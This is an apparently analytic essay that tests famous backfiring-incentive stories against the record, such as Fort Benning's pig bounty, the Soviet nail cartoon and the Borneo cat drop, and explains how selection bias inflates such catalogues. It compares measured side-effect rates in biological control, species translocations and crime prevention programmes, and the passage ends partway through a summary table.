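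The southern population had also started unusually low. Earlier surveys had put it at 2.45 pigs per square kilometre in 2005 and 2.74 in 2006, so part of the increase may have been a recovery from the drought. Hunters could claim the bounty for pigs from anywhere on the post, including the northern area, so there was no comparison area to show how many pigs there would have been without it.

The bounty may have made little difference. Hunters handed in 1,138 tails during the study, for a total of $57,296. *Wild Pig Management Case Study* (Ditchkoff and Mitchell, 2009) states that before the bounty, unpaid hunters reported killing between 499 and 1,270 pigs a season, or 939 on average. About a third of hunters never returned their report cards. If they killed pigs at the same rate as the rest, the usual total was about 1,400, more than the Army paid for in nine months. As with the snake rewards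 in India, the documents fit futility better than perversity.

There were also rumours about bought tails. The owner of a meat-processing business told Freakonomics that people occasionally phoned to ask for tails, and a taxidermist said a friend's pig farm had received similar requests. Holtfreter did not believe some of the hunters' reports, such as one of 30 pigs killed on a sandy hill where the Army drove tanks. A biologist in the office that collected the tails said he had no record of cheating, and his colleague declined to comment. This is more evidence than the cobra story has, but the cheating remains an allegation, and few of the people Freakonomics interviewed thought it was widespread.

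Ditchkoff and colleagues did not compare bait and trophy hunting with bought tails, although according to some catalogue entries their study found bait and trophy hunting more important. They mention fraud as a common problem with bounties but never estimate how much of it occurred at Fort Benning. Bought tails could explain how the Army paid for so many pigs without reducing their number, but not why the number rose, since a hunter who buys a tail from a farm doesn't add a pig to the woods. Bait or acorns could explain the increase.

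The rise in numbers was therefore documented at the time. The usual explanation is a hypothesis that people have embellished into a finding, and the fraud is alleged without proof.

### Skulls, nails and parachuted cats

The palaeontologist G. H. R. von Koenigswald told the story about the skull fragments himself. In *Meeting Prehistoric Man* (1956), he recalls searching for the remains of an early human skull at Sangiran, on Java, in 1937. He offered local collectors ten cents for every further piece, and discovered that they were breaking the larger fragments to have more to sell.

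This is a first-hand account, and it doesn't flatter the man who wrote it. But he published it almost twenty years later, and the collectors left no account of their own. The skull still exists, and a specialist could test at least part of the story, because fresh breaks in fossil bone look different from ancient ones.

The case is documented, but retellings exaggerate the damage. In some of them, people smash whole skulls and burn the rest in revenge when von Koenigswald stops paying. In his own account, they broke up pieces of a single skull that was already in fragments, and he put together most of the skullcap. The payments meant extra expense and work for him, but they also got him the fossil.

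The story of the Soviet nail factory has no such witness. In the usual version, planners set the factory a target for the number of nails, and it made a great many tiny, useless ones. When they changed the target to weight, it made a few gigantic ones. The earliest known source is a cartoon in *Krokodil*, a Soviet satirical magazine, that shows a single enormous nail fulfilling the factory's entire plan. The tiny nails and the change of target seem to be later additions. Nobody has identified the factory, its town or the year, so the story is a joke rather than a documented event.

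The cartoonist was mocking something that did happen, however. Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), which drew on interviews with émigrés who had worked in Soviet industry, describes managers who chose products according to how easily they would fulfil the plan. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories were making chandeliers as heavy as possible because the plan measured their output in tons. A catalogue could use the chandeliers instead of the nails to make nearly the same point.

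The nail story also fits the argument about stated targets better than the pest stories do, which is awkward because the nail story is the fictional one. The factory in the cartoon meets its target but sacrifices usefulness, which the target leaves out.

The story of the cats of Borneo also fits that argument, and this one is based on a real event. In the full version of the story, the World Health Organization sprayed houses with the insecticide DDT to stop malaria. The spray killed the wasps that kept thatch-eating caterpillars in check, so roofs fell in. It also poisoned insects, which geckos ate, and cats died after eating the geckos. Rats then multiplied, and the British air force had to parachute in 14,000 cats.

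The air force did drop cats in March 1960, along with other supplies, over the remote highlands of Sarawak, then a British colony. Newspaper reports soon afterwards mentioned 23 cats. The figure of 14,000, about 600 times as large, came later. In 1963 F. Y. Cheng described in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization* how moth larvae damaged roofs after houses were sprayed, but those houses were in North Borneo, a different colony. Later storytellers combined the two events into a single chain.

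The part of the chain from insects through geckos to cats has the least support. Cats that rubbed against sprayed walls could have swallowed the poison when they licked their fur, without eating a single gecko. People at the time blamed the spraying for the loss of cats, and they may well have been right, but no census of cats or rats seems to exist. *Parachuting Cats and Crushed Eggs* (2008), Patrick O'Shaughnessy's history of the dispute over DDT, examines the whole tale. The drop and the damaged roofs were documented at the time, but the story as usually told is heavily embellished.

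### Whether a story has to be true

People who use these stories have a reasonable defence. A teacher who tells the cobra story wants students to see how a reward can go wrong, and a fable can show that as well as a true story can. People learn from the boy who cried wolf without asking whether he existed. The presenter of Freakonomics made a related argument when he admitted that the evidence from Fort Benning was "a bit murky" but thought the pattern "pretty clear".

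The defence works when a story is used to explain a mechanism, because a reader can learn the mechanism even if every detail of the story is false. The cobra story, for example, helps show when people will breed a pest for money. Suppose the government pays *b* for each animal, breeding one costs *c*, and catching a wild one costs *w*. Leaving aside the risk of punishment, breeding is profitable if *c* is less than *b*, but it is a better choice than catching wild animals only if *c* is also less than *w*.

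The reader cannot learn from it whether the conditions hold anywhere. For cobras they probably did not, since *w* was low and *c* was very high. For pigs' tails *c* was low. The taxidermist near Fort Benning said that a piglet cost five or ten dollars, and the Army was paying up to forty. Because this price comes from somebody who knew the local market, it is evidence, as an invented price would not be, that cheating would have been profitable, though not that many people cheated. People tell a good story about backfiring bounties whether bounties backfire often or rarely, so the story's existence should not change anybody's estimate of how often they do.

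A fictional example can also do harm by teaching people to see a mechanism that isn't there. Fort Benning really did end up with more pigs after the Army paid hunters for tails, but anyone who knows the cobra story will suspect the hunters of fraud and want stricter checks, which would have done nothing about bait or acorns.

So the presenter's appeal to a pattern needs several sound, independent cases. If one report of an event triples the odds that it happened, five independent reports multiply the odds by 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243. But the odds only triple if four of the five writers are repeating what the first one wrote.

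The Hanoi story has spread in this dependent way. Vann told Franceschini that the idea of a perverse incentive was new to him when the producers of Freakonomics phoned in 2012, and that economists and business journalists began to cite his article after the broadcast. Gilbert, Franceschini and Saigoneer all interviewed him. Another Saigoneer article, *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*, draws on Vann through Freakonomics and on the travel site Atlas Obscura. All five accounts therefore rely on one historian's research. The 2012 programme also presented cobras, rats and pigs as three examples of bounties that backfired, but the rats were the only case for which it had a historian who had found evidence that people bred the animals for the money.

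## Why failures are recorded and harmless interventions forgotten

Before the Hanoi rat hunt could appear in a catalogue, the bounty had to do some harm, an official had to notice the harm, and somebody had to blame the bounty for it. Then somebody had to write the story down, other people had to retell it, and a compiler had to choose it. A case can drop out at any of these six stages, and is more likely to if little went wrong. This selection bias distorts the record, because a case's chance of being included depends on how it turned out.

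### From the event to the catalogue

Harm is easy to miss unless somebody is already counting. We know how much the number of pigs rose at Fort Benning only because Ditchkoff and colleagues were already studying them when the Army introduced its bounty. Without a count, people are more likely to notice a farm full of rats than a slow fall in the number of rats.

When something goes wrong, people look for a cause, and a new policy is an obvious candidate. They rarely investigate why nothing went wrong. The search for a cause can also add cases that don't belong in the catalogues. Acorns may have contributed more than the bounty to the increase in pigs at Fort Benning, but the catalogues list the bounty as the cause.

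Interventions that cause trouble also leave more records than harmless ones. Punjab's snake rewards caused no known scandal and appear as one row in Eickelbeck's table. If people had farmed cobras to collect the rewards, there would probably be a report, and perhaps a historian's article.

The final list can be badly skewed even if no single stage has a large bias. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 policies backfired and another 1,000 worked without serious harm. At each of the five stages after the event, a backfiring policy has a 60 percent chance of getting through and a successful one has a 40 percent chance. On average, the final list would include about 78 policies that backfired and 10 that worked.

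| Stage | Policies that backfired | Policies that worked |
|---|---|---|
| It happens | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Somebody notices the result | 600 | 400 |
| Somebody traces it to the policy | 360 | 160 |
| Somebody writes it down | 216 | 64 |
| Other people retell it | 130 | 26 |
| A compiler collects it | 78 | 10 |

The backfiring policies are only 1.5 times as likely as the successful ones to pass each stage, but they are about 7.6 times (1.5<sup>5</sup>) as likely to pass all five. The reporting rate, the share of cases with a given outcome that end up in the collection, is about 8 percent for the failures and 1 percent for the successes. If only 100 of 1,000 policies had backfired, the collection would contain about 8 failures and 9 successes. A reader would think that nearly half of such policies backfire, when only 10 percent do. A catalogue of unintended consequences is even more skewed,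 because its compiler rejects every uneventful success at the last stage.

### What people click on

Researchers have tested the later stages experimentally, but mostly with news and urban legends rather than stories about policy. The largest set of experiments comes from Upworthy, a website known for clickbait, which showed visitors different headlines for the same story to see which got more clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, obtained 22,743 Upworthy trials and analysed the 12,448 that compared different headlines.

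In a headline of average length, each negative word (such as "wrong" or "awful") raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. Visitors clicked on 1.39 percent of headlines on average, so one negative word would add only about three clicks per 10,000 appearances of the headline. If ten editors in a row each gave a story the same 2.3 percent advantage, the combined advantage would be about 26 percent, but the experiment tested only one step.

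The effect was strongest for stories about government and the economy, where most catalogue cases come from. It did not hold for all bad news. Words associated with sadness raised the click rate, but words associated with fear lowered it, and the result for anger was inconclusive.

Matias (2024), who had helped publish the Upworthy archive, reported that 22 percent of its tests may not have assigned headlines at random. The likely cause was a cache, a temporary store of web pages, which may have shown everyone the same headline until it refreshed. Aubin Le Quere and Ebersole, in *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive*, put the number of affected tests at 7,004. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the doubtful tests and got nearly identical results.

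Facebook users, however, seem to engage less with negative news. Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, examined 6.1 million posts by 97 news organisations in six countries. They estimate that only 12.6 percent were negative, and that these got about 15 percent fewer reactions and 13 percent fewer comments than other posts. Overall, people shared negative and non-negative posts at about the same rate.

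The two results are compatible. Robertson and colleagues compared different wordings of the same story, so they could isolate the effect of the words. Talaga and colleagues compared posts about different events, and many people who read about a fatal accident will not want to press "like". Still, negativity gave no clear advantage in sharing, which is the closest thing on Facebook to retelling.

### What survives retelling

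Psychologists study retelling with transmission chains, in which one person reads a story and writes it out from memory, the next person does the same with that version, and so on.

*The sky is falling* (Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 92 chains of four people each passed along a story about a young woman flying to Australia. Some events were plainly good, such as her move to business class, and others plainly bad, such as sitting next to a man with a nasty cold. Others were ambiguous, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her. The bad events survived better than the good ones, and people increasingly interpreted the ambiguous events negatively as the story passed along the chain. Anxious participants did not do this more than others, although the researchers had expected them to.

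Researchers pointed out two gaps in the experiment in an online journal club, Cognition and Culture's *The sky is falling* (2017). Piers Kelly asked what would have happened if participants had believed the story was true, since fiction needs problems to be interesting but true stories can be dull. Thomas Müller noted that the study had not compared good and bad events with neutral ones, so people might remember anything emotional better than routine events.

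Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, partly fills the second gap. He ran two experiments in which people read either a negative or a neutral version of the same short story, with only one detail changed. Chains of three people retelling the story kept more of the negative version. A different group, who only had to decide whether to share the story online, also chose to share the negative version more often. The chains also preserved stories about threats better, but people were not significantly more willing to share them.

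Other studies differ on whether the emotion has to be negative. *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* reports a strong advantage for negative emotional content and none for positive. But Stubbersfield had 120 people read and recall urban legends in chains of three, and they recalled highly emotional legends more accurately whether the emotion was positive or negative. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018), in *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions…*, ran six online studies of what people chose to pass on, and in the first two people more often chose pleasant, calm items. Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Social transmission favours the ‘morally good’ over the ‘merely arousing’*, likewise found an advantage for stories of good behaviour. The bias towards bad news therefore seems fairly reliable when people retell a story from memory,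 but weaker and less consistent when they only decide whether to pass it on.

AI systems now do some of the retelling. *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) reports that an early version of ChatGPT also kept more of the bad events than the good ones when it summarised the story about the flight and then summarised its own summary.

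Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, sent an invented news article through 100 successive retellings by Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, and repeated the process 100 times. The town's name survived every time, but percentages, quotations and hedges such as "likely to" mostly disappeared within the first few retellings. In a separate test with social media posts, strong emotion faded, so these systems do not make every story more dramatic. For catalogues, the loss of hedges and percentages probably matters more. The London newspaper that first mentioned cobra breeding hedged the claim with "it was alleged", and people usually state base rates as percentages.

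### Disgusting legends and surprising policies

The best evidence about compilers themselves comes from a study of urban legends, *Emotional Selection in Memes* (Heath, Bell and Sternberg, 2001). It examined whether legends spread because people find them informative or because they arouse emotion. The study focused on disgust because it is not obvious that anyone would want to pass on disgusting stories.

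In one study, 63 students rated 112 legends. The students were more willing to pass on a legend if they found it plausible. They were also more willing if it disgusted them, even after the researchers controlled for plausibility and the quality of the story.

In the second study, an experiment, the researchers wrote mild, medium and strong versions of 12 legends and gave 42 students one version of each. In a story about a rat in a soda bottle, for example, a man notices the smell before drinking, drinks the soda, or swallows pieces of the rat. On a seven-point scale, students rated their willingness to pass on the strong versions 0.71 points higher than for the mild ones. They were no more willing to pass on the medium versions than the mild ones. Students also rated the strong versions, which they were most willing to pass on, as the least plausible.

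For the third study, Heath and colleagues searched ten urban-legend websites for 76 disgusting legends. Each additional disgusting element, such as contact with rats or eating something foul, raised a legend's chance of appearing on one more site by about 20 percent. The students' ratings of a legend's plausibility did not significantly predict how many sites had it.

This study also has a selection problem. Its legends came from those same websites and from published collections, so the sample could not include disgusting stories that no compiler wanted. The result about disgust is also less secure than it once seemed. Acerbi found no advantage for a disgusting version of a story about a hospital outbreak, and people were slightly less willing to share it anonymously than the neutral version. However, both versions were about an infectious disease, so the neutral one may already have been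 fairly unpleasant.

In the first study by Heath and colleagues, interest predicted willingness to retell a legend more strongly than disgust did, and surprise had about the same effect as disgust. The cobra story isn't popular because of disgust, but it has a surprising ending that takes one sentence to tell. An irrigation scheme that slowly spreads a parasite among people who were never part of the plan does more harm but has no twist. This may be why the best-known entries are perverse effects.

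### Who wants these stories

Some people also have a political use for stories of failed interventions. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), Albert Hirschman gave the name "perversity thesis" to the claim that a reform will backfire. He traced it through three waves of opposition, first to the French Revolution, then to universal suffrage, and then to the welfare state. His recent examples included Charles Murray's *Losing Ground* (1984), which argued that American welfare programmes had increased poverty.

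The claim that a reform will backfire is useful to its opponents because it lets them avoid attacking the reform's aim. Few politicians want to argue in public against feeding the poor, but they can say that they care about the poor too and that the programme will increase poverty. Hirschman also thought the argument had the appeal of an old myth, in which people who try to change the order of things suffer for their arrogance.

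He did not deny that some perverse effects are real. He also did not think that only conservatives argue this way, and a later chapter describes similar habits among reformers, such as warning that disaster will follow unless we act. Demand for a story is not evidence that it is false, but it helps explain why one story is retold for decades while a better-documented one remains little known.

Hirschman noticed that welcome side effects get little attention. Compulsory military service taught many recruits to read, and compulsory schooling made it easier for mothers to take paid work. Such effects don't need fixing, so researchers have less reason to study them.

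### Lists that select successes

Other lists leave out the failures. Since the early 1970s, an American prize now known as the Franz Edelman Award has gone to organisations that have used mathematical optimization and related methods with large, demonstrated benefits. The delivery company UPS won in 2016 for route-planning software that it expected to save its drivers about 100 million miles a year. Organisations enter projects they are proud of and would have no reason to enter a routing system that saved nothing.

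Somebody who read only about the Edelman winners would conclude that optimizing for a stated target works extremely well, while a reader of only the list of perverse incentives would conclude the opposite. Both lists could be accurate in every detail, because there are enough cases of each kind to fill a list. We also learn little about side effects from the winners, since entrants have to show what the organisation gained and have little incentive to look for people who lost.

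The direction of the bias often depends on who keeps the record. Biological pest control is known for a few much-cited disasters, while drug companies have not published some trials that showed harm.

Even professional analysts can look only for a rule's unintended harms, and the longer they do so, the worse any rule will look. In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), the legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz examined risk tradeoff analysis, the study of whether a rule that reduces one danger increases another. They found that scholars, courts and government agencies had paid much more attention to unintended harms than to unintended benefits, and saw no good reason to treat the two differently. In 1999, for instance, a US appeals court told the Environmental Protection Agency to consider that ground-level ozone, which damages the lungs, also blocks some ultraviolet light.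 But measures against ozone can also reduce other pollutants.

Agencies can correct for this by counting beneficial side effects. When the US Environmental Protection Agency limited mercury from power plants in 2011, it valued the quantifiable benefits of less mercury at $4 million to $6 million a year. It put the total benefits at $37 billion to $90 billion a year, nearly all from an accompanying reduction in fine particles. Critics objected that a mercury rule should not be justified by benefits from something else. Whether or not they were right, a catalogue of harmful side effects would omit the particle reduction, although it was by far the largest effect in the agency's calculation.

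### Wald's missing bombers

Survivorship bias is the form of selection bias in which people examine only the cases that lasted in memory or in the record. The usual example is a story about Abraham Wald, a mathematician who worked for the US military during the Second World War. In the story, officers show him where returning bombers have bullet holes and propose to put armour there. Wald tells them to armour the places without holes, because the planes hit there did not come back.

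By the standard applied to the cobras and rats, this story is documented but embellished. Wald wrote a series of memoranda on the problem in 1943, as a member of the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. They are technical papers on estimating a plane's vulnerability and do not describe a confrontation with officers. The evidence for the officers' mistake is a 1980 memoir by W. Allen Wallis, who had directed the group. He recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts where returning planes had the most hits. The familiar picture of a bomber covered in red dots is a modern illustration with made-up data.

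Wald's method is more useful than the anecdote. In one of his worked examples, 400 planes go out and 380 return. Of the 380, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Wald assumed that enemy fire had brought down all 20 missing planes. Adding these to the 60 that returned with hits means that 80 planes must have been hit at least once.

Let *q* be the chance that a plane survives a single hit, and suppose it is the same for every hit. The 32 planes that returned with one hit then stand for 32/*q* planes that would have returned with one hit if the bullets had been harmless. The 20 planes with two hits stand for 20/*q*<sup>2</sup>, and so on, and together these groups must add up to 80:

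32/*q* + 20/*q*<sup>2</sup> + 4/*q*<sup>3</sup> + 2/*q*<sup>4</sup> + 2/*q*<sup>5</sup> = 80

The solution is *q* ≈ 0.85, so each hit had about a 15 percent chance of bringing down the plane. Wald extended the method to individual parts of the aircraft by adding an assumption about how enemy fire was spread over them. If a part has fewer holes than expected from its share of the fire, hits there are probably more dangerous.

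Wald's data on aircraft damage left out the planes that were lost, whereas a catalogue of unintended consequences leaves out the interventions that did no harm. Wald could still estimate something about the missing planes because he knew that 400 had taken off and could reasonably assume what had happened to the 20 that did not return. The compiler of a list of failed bounties does not know how many bounties governments have offered.

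## How often side effects occur where every intervention was counted

In a few fields, researchers know roughly how many interventions there have been, so they can estimate a base rate for side effects. Biologists who fight weeds with imported insects have a world list of releases that goes back to 1863. Criminologists have gathered hundreds of evaluations of crime prevention programmes, including many that never appeared in a journal.

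The published rates range from about 0.1 percent to more than a third. But the researchers included different interventions, set different thresholds for harm and searched in different places, so comparing the percentages directly is misleading.

### Insects released against weeds

Many serious weeds are foreign plants that people moved without their natural enemies. In biological control, biologists import one of those enemies, usually an insect, and release it as an "agent" to eat the weed. An agent breeds and spreads by itself, which makes the method cheap but mistakes hard to undo. The obvious side effect is that the agent may eat other plants too.

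Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, counted 512 agents released up to May 2012. They took 365 from an earlier world list and found another 147 by searching the literature and asking experts. Then they looked for published reports of agents attacking other plants, and graded each case on a five-step scale adapted from one that New Zealand's regulator uses:

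- Minimal: the agent occasionally feeds on the other plant but rarely develops on it.
- Minor: it damages some of the plants, which recover.
- Moderate: it lives permanently on the other plant and affects reproduction across the population.
- Major: the effect on the plant's population is easy to detect.
- Massive: the population declines rapidly, or the species disappears.

Forty-three agents, or 8.4 percent of the total, fed on plants other than their targets. The effect was minimal for 33 of these and minor for 6. Only 4 agents, or 0.8 percent, reduced the population of another plant, and all the plants they harmed were cacti or thistles.

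The cactus moth is the worst of the four. Biologists released it on Caribbean islands in the 1950s against native prickly pears, which people then regarded as weeds. It later reached Florida, where it may wipe out one rare cactus, and Suckling and Sforza think it is likely to attack some of the roughly 87 other native species. It still counts as only one agent out of 512.

Suckling and Sforza's figure of 0.8 percent depends partly on their assumption that somebody would probably have noticed if an agent had reduced a plant's population. That is plausible for a large cactus but less so for an inconspicuous herb on remote grazing land. They also had enough information to grade only 140 of the 193 cases they found.

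Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, used a lower threshold, counting any attack in the field on a native or useful plant, however brief. They searched theses, unpublished reports and messages from researchers as well as the earlier reviews. They found that 60 of 457 agents deliberately released by 2008, or 13.1 percent, had attacked such plants. Some agents were released in several countries or against several weeds, so the paper also counted releases, and found that 122 of 1,517, or 8.0 percent, led to an attack.

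Many of these attacks did little damage. When insects have eaten most of a weed, they sometimes chew unrelated plants nearby for a few days or weeks, although they can't breed on those plants. They may also spill over onto the weed's relatives for as long as the weed survives. An agent is most likely to reduce another plant's population if it can live on that plant without the weed. Hinz and colleagues know of no case in which spillover alone reduced a population, but they say few studies have checked.

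The count probably has errors in both directions. The researchers think they missed undocumented attacks by insects with broad diets released in the early years. But if an agent released against four weeds in one country attacked another plant, they usually couldn't tell which release was responsible, so they counted all four as harmful. This inflates the figure for harmful releases but not the one for harmful agents.

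The rate was higher when agents spread to further countries naturally or by accident. Of the 67 agents that did so, 14 (20.9 percent) attacked other plants there. Approval based only on risks in the country of release would miss this harm.

Both research teams work in biological control and want people to use it. Suckling and Sforza describe the failure to use it as a significant opportunity cost. But they report the mild cases as well as the serious ones, so a reader who finds their threshold too generous can choose another.

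### Species moved for conservation

Conservationists also move animals and plants, back to places where they used to live or to new places where they might survive. In 2021, Ben Novak, Ryan Phelan and Michele Weber reviewed 125 years of these translocations in the United States. They found records for 1,013 species and subspecies according to their abstract, or 1,014 according to The Wildlife Society's *Successful translocations produce intended ecological results*. Only one of these translocations had reduced biodiversity, a rate of about 0.1 percent.

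The exception was the watercress darter, a small endangered fish. The US Fish and Wildlife Service put 200 of them into Tapawingo Spring in Alabama, outside their natural range, according to a letter to the agency from the American Fisheries Society (2022). The introduced fish displaced another darter, which biologists had thought was a common species but which turned out to be a separate one found in only three Alabama counties.

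Novak is the lead scientist of Revive & Restore, an organisation that hopes to bring back extinct animals such as mammoths. His review appeared in the organisation's special journal issue, *Intended Consequences*, which it calls a "deliberate counterweight" to worries about unintended consequences. Like a catalogue of failures, the issue was compiled with a purpose, but the review counts all the interventions, which makes it possible to calculate how often side effects occurred.

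Some of the review's methods favoured a reassuring result. According to The Wildlife Society, the reviewers looked at species that had persisted after their release. A population that dies out is unlikely to crowd out other species for long, but it could introduce a disease before it disappears. The reviewers also counted a translocation with no clear side effects as positive, because a missing species had returned. This makes the benefits look larger but doesn't change the count of harms.

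The decision to include only translocations for conservation probably mattered more. In all the other harmful cases the reviewers found, people had moved species for economic or cultural reasons, such as providing fish for anglers. The reviewers reported separately that, across all kinds of biological control, 42 of 3,014 agents worldwide, or 1.4 percent, had harmed whole ecosystems. All 42 were first released before the 1980s.

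Strayer (2022), in *Comment*, argued that the review had overestimated the successes of translocations and minimised their risks. Novak, Phelan and Weber (2022) replied in *Response to Strayer (2022)*, which Revive & Restore funded. They said that Strayer had not named any conservation translocation that harmed an ecosystem, and that conservationists have often tried again after a translocated species failed to establish itself, as with the Miami blue butterfly.

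Asking for a counterexample is reasonable if the critic claims to know of other harmful cases. But we would also expect few known cases if hardly anyone had checked.

The fisheries society's letter contains a possible second case. In Hawaii Volcanoes National Park, conservationists brought together two endangered Hawaiian tree species that grow apart in nature, and the trees produced vigorous hybrids. To protect one of the species, managers had to destroy the hybrids and the introduced trees of the other species. This case may fall below the review's threshold because the managers dealt with the problem, but including it would double the rate. The society nevertheless writes in the same letter that "there has been only one case" of a conservation translocation with negative unintended consequences, although that count comes from a review of American records.

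Pearson and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating unintended consequences of intentional species introductions and eradications*, found a far higher rate. They examined 111 published case studies from around the world in which people had introduced or eradicated a species for conservation, and 36 percent of the cases had unintended outcomes. In 10 percent, these were the only outcomes reported, and in the other 26 percent there were intended outcomes as well. Some of the unintended outcomes were fairly innocuous.

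The 36 percent is a share of published case studies, not of all interventions. Researchers may be more likely to study a site where something seems to have gone wrong, which would make the figure too high. But Pearson and colleagues found that studies that examined more of the interactions between species reported unintended outcomes more often, so some of the other studies probably missed them, and nobody knows which error is larger.

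The dispute continued in July 2026, when Charles Foley, a conservation scientist, and Kenneth Coe published a commentary on the news site Mongabay. They object to a recent trend of moving antelope and other hoofed animals outside their natural range, and call such introductions "a gamble we consistently lose". They support this claim about frequency with only a few chosen cases, one of which is a success by their own account. People moved 77 hirola, a rare antelope, to a Kenyan national park between 1963 and 1996, and about 75 live there today.

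Foley and Coe's main example of failure is mesquite, a shrub from South and Central America. Development agencies distributed it in East Africa in the 1970s and 1980s to hold back the desert and feed livestock, and it now crowds out pasture across large parts of Kenya and Ethiopia. Foley and Coe classify this as a conservation introduction. Novak's team would presumably have classified it as an economic one and excluded it, even if it had happened in the United States.

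The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Foley and Coe regard translocation within a species' former range as a helpful tool and object only to introductions elsewhere. The American review counts both kinds of move together, and its one harmful case was an introduction outside the natural range. If, hypothetically, 100 of the 1,014 species had been introduced outside their natural range, the rate of harm for those would be 1 percent rather than 0.1 percent. Counting introductions separately would do more to settle the argument than more examples from either side.

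### Programmes that increased crime

The criminologist Joan McCord argued that crime prevention programmes can harm participants, and that evaluators should test them for safety as well as success. Welsh and Rocque (2014), in *When crime prevention harms*, set out to measure how often this happens. They used 15 reviews from the Campbell Collaboration, a research network that collects published and unpublished evaluations of social programmes. Each evaluation compared offending in a treated group and a control group.

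In 22 of 574 evaluations (3.8 percent), the treated group did significantly worse than the control group on a measure of crime. The rate varied widely between programmes. It was 2 out of 7 for Scared Straight, which takes teenagers into prisons to frighten them out of crime, 5 out of 32 for boot camps, and 5 out of 154 for drug courts. Seven other kinds of programme, including mentoring, had no harmful results.

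The 3.8 percent figure is for perverse effects, not side effects, so it does not show how often such programmes damaged participants' health, schooling or families. It is relevant to the catalogues because they are full of stories about perverse effects, and it supports Hirschman's view that these effects are unusual. Programmes failed to achieve anything far more often. Some evaluations reported more than one effect, and of the 645 effects reported, 391 were neither clearly good nor clearly bad, nearly 18 for each harmful one.

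Chance may account for some of the 22 harmful results. At the usual threshold, a study of a programme that has no effect has a 5 percent chance of a significant result, and half of those results will show harm. If none of the 574 programmes had had any effect, about 14 would still have looked harmful. Many did reduce crime, so chance probably produced fewer than that. Chance would produce about four harmful results among 154 drug court studies, close to the five that Welsh and Rocque found. It would produce fewer than one among 32 boot camp studies, so it is a much less likely explanation for the five found there.

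The same test can also miss real harm. One of the Scared Straight studies had only 60 participants, and in a group that small a programme has to do a lot of harm before the result is statistically significant.

Fifteen of the 22 harmful results, or about two-thirds, came from unpublished dissertations and government reports. A search of only published work would have found seven. Welsh and Rocque see this as support for McCord's complaint that harmful findings often go unreported. Confirming that would require knowing what share of all 574 evaluations was unpublished. If that share was also about two-thirds, harmful results were no more likely than others to stay unpublished.

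### Mosquito nets and a four-hour limit

For some interventions, critics predicted a particular harm and researchers later measured it.

Aid programmes hand out insecticide-treated mosquito nets because trials have shown that the nets prevent malaria and save children's lives. News reports have described people using the nets for fishing, as wedding veils and as chicken coops. In *Claims about the Misuse of Insecticide-Treated Mosquito Nets*, Eisele, Thwing and Keating (2011) looked for evidence of misuse and found only one peer-reviewed study that reported it.

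That study was *Unforeseen misuses of bed nets in fishing villages along Lake Victoria* (Minakawa, Dida and colleagues, 2008). It reported that people in seven Kenyan villages were using 283 nets to dry fish, 72 of which they also used for fishing. The misuse was real, but it is likely to be more common in lakeside fishing villages than almost anywhere else.

Eisele and colleagues cite a 2008 survey of Luangwa, a Zambian district where many people depend on fishing and more than 80 percent of households owned a treated net. Only 3 percent of households said they used their nets for anything except protection from mosquitoes, though some may not have wanted to admit other uses. Surveys in Niger and Kenya also found that households kept at least 95 percent of the nets they received free, which counts against the claim that people sell them.

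Misuse of bed nets may seem more common than it is because anyone can see a net in a river, while reporters don't see families using nets properly indoors at night. Nets wear out after two or three years, so some of those in rivers may already have been too worn to use over a bed.

Local rates can still be much higher. Larsen, Welsh and colleagues (2018), in *Widespread mosquito net fishing in the Barotse floodplain*, interviewed fishery staff and traditional leaders in western Zambia, all of whom reported that people regularly fished with the nets. The interviews do not show what share of households did so. Even 3 percent might be enough for every fishery officer to have seen it.

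The share of households is also a poor measure of the damage to fish. *Fishing with bed nets on Lake Tanganyika* (McLean, Byanaku and colleagues, 2014) reports that health workers saw people catching small fry near the shore with bed nets, despite laws that protect the fish there by banning fine nets. A few families could do that kind of harm even if nearly all the other nets hung over beds.

The other prediction came from critics of a waiting-time target for English hospitals, who feared that staff would rush patients or manipulate the figures. From 2004, hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98 percent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and later 95 percent. Managers who missed the target could lose their jobs, according to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

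In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman used data from all 155 hospital trusts in England for 2003 to 2006. They found that waiting times fell dramatically, with no evidence of any of the harmful effects people had predicted.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, did find side effects. They used the bunching of patients' departures around the four-hour limit to estimate that the policy shortened affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes. It also led doctors to give more treatment and admit more patients to hospital. Some of those admissions might count as gaming, since admission ends the measured wait. But mortality fell by 14 percent, a beneficial side effect the critics had not predicted.

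All 155 trusts were responding to one policy, so they count as one thoroughly studied case, not 155 interventions. New Zealand later set a six-hour target, and staff in at least four health districts did game it. They stopped the clock for patients who were still in the department, or moved them to short-stay units that existed only in name.

### Why the rates differ by a factor of 360

The table lists the counts from the lowest rate to the highest.

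| Source | Reference class | What counted as harm | Where the researchers looked | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revive & Restore | Species and subspecies moved for conservation in the US | Loss of biodiversity | Records covering 125 years | 1 of 1,014 | 0.1% |
| Suckling and Sforza | Agents released against weeds | Decline in another plant's population | Published reports, to May 2012 | 4 of 512 | 0.8% |
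| Welsh and Rocque | Evaluations of crime prevention programmes | Significantly worse result on crime than the control group | 15 reviews, including unpublished studies | 22 of 574 | 3.8% |
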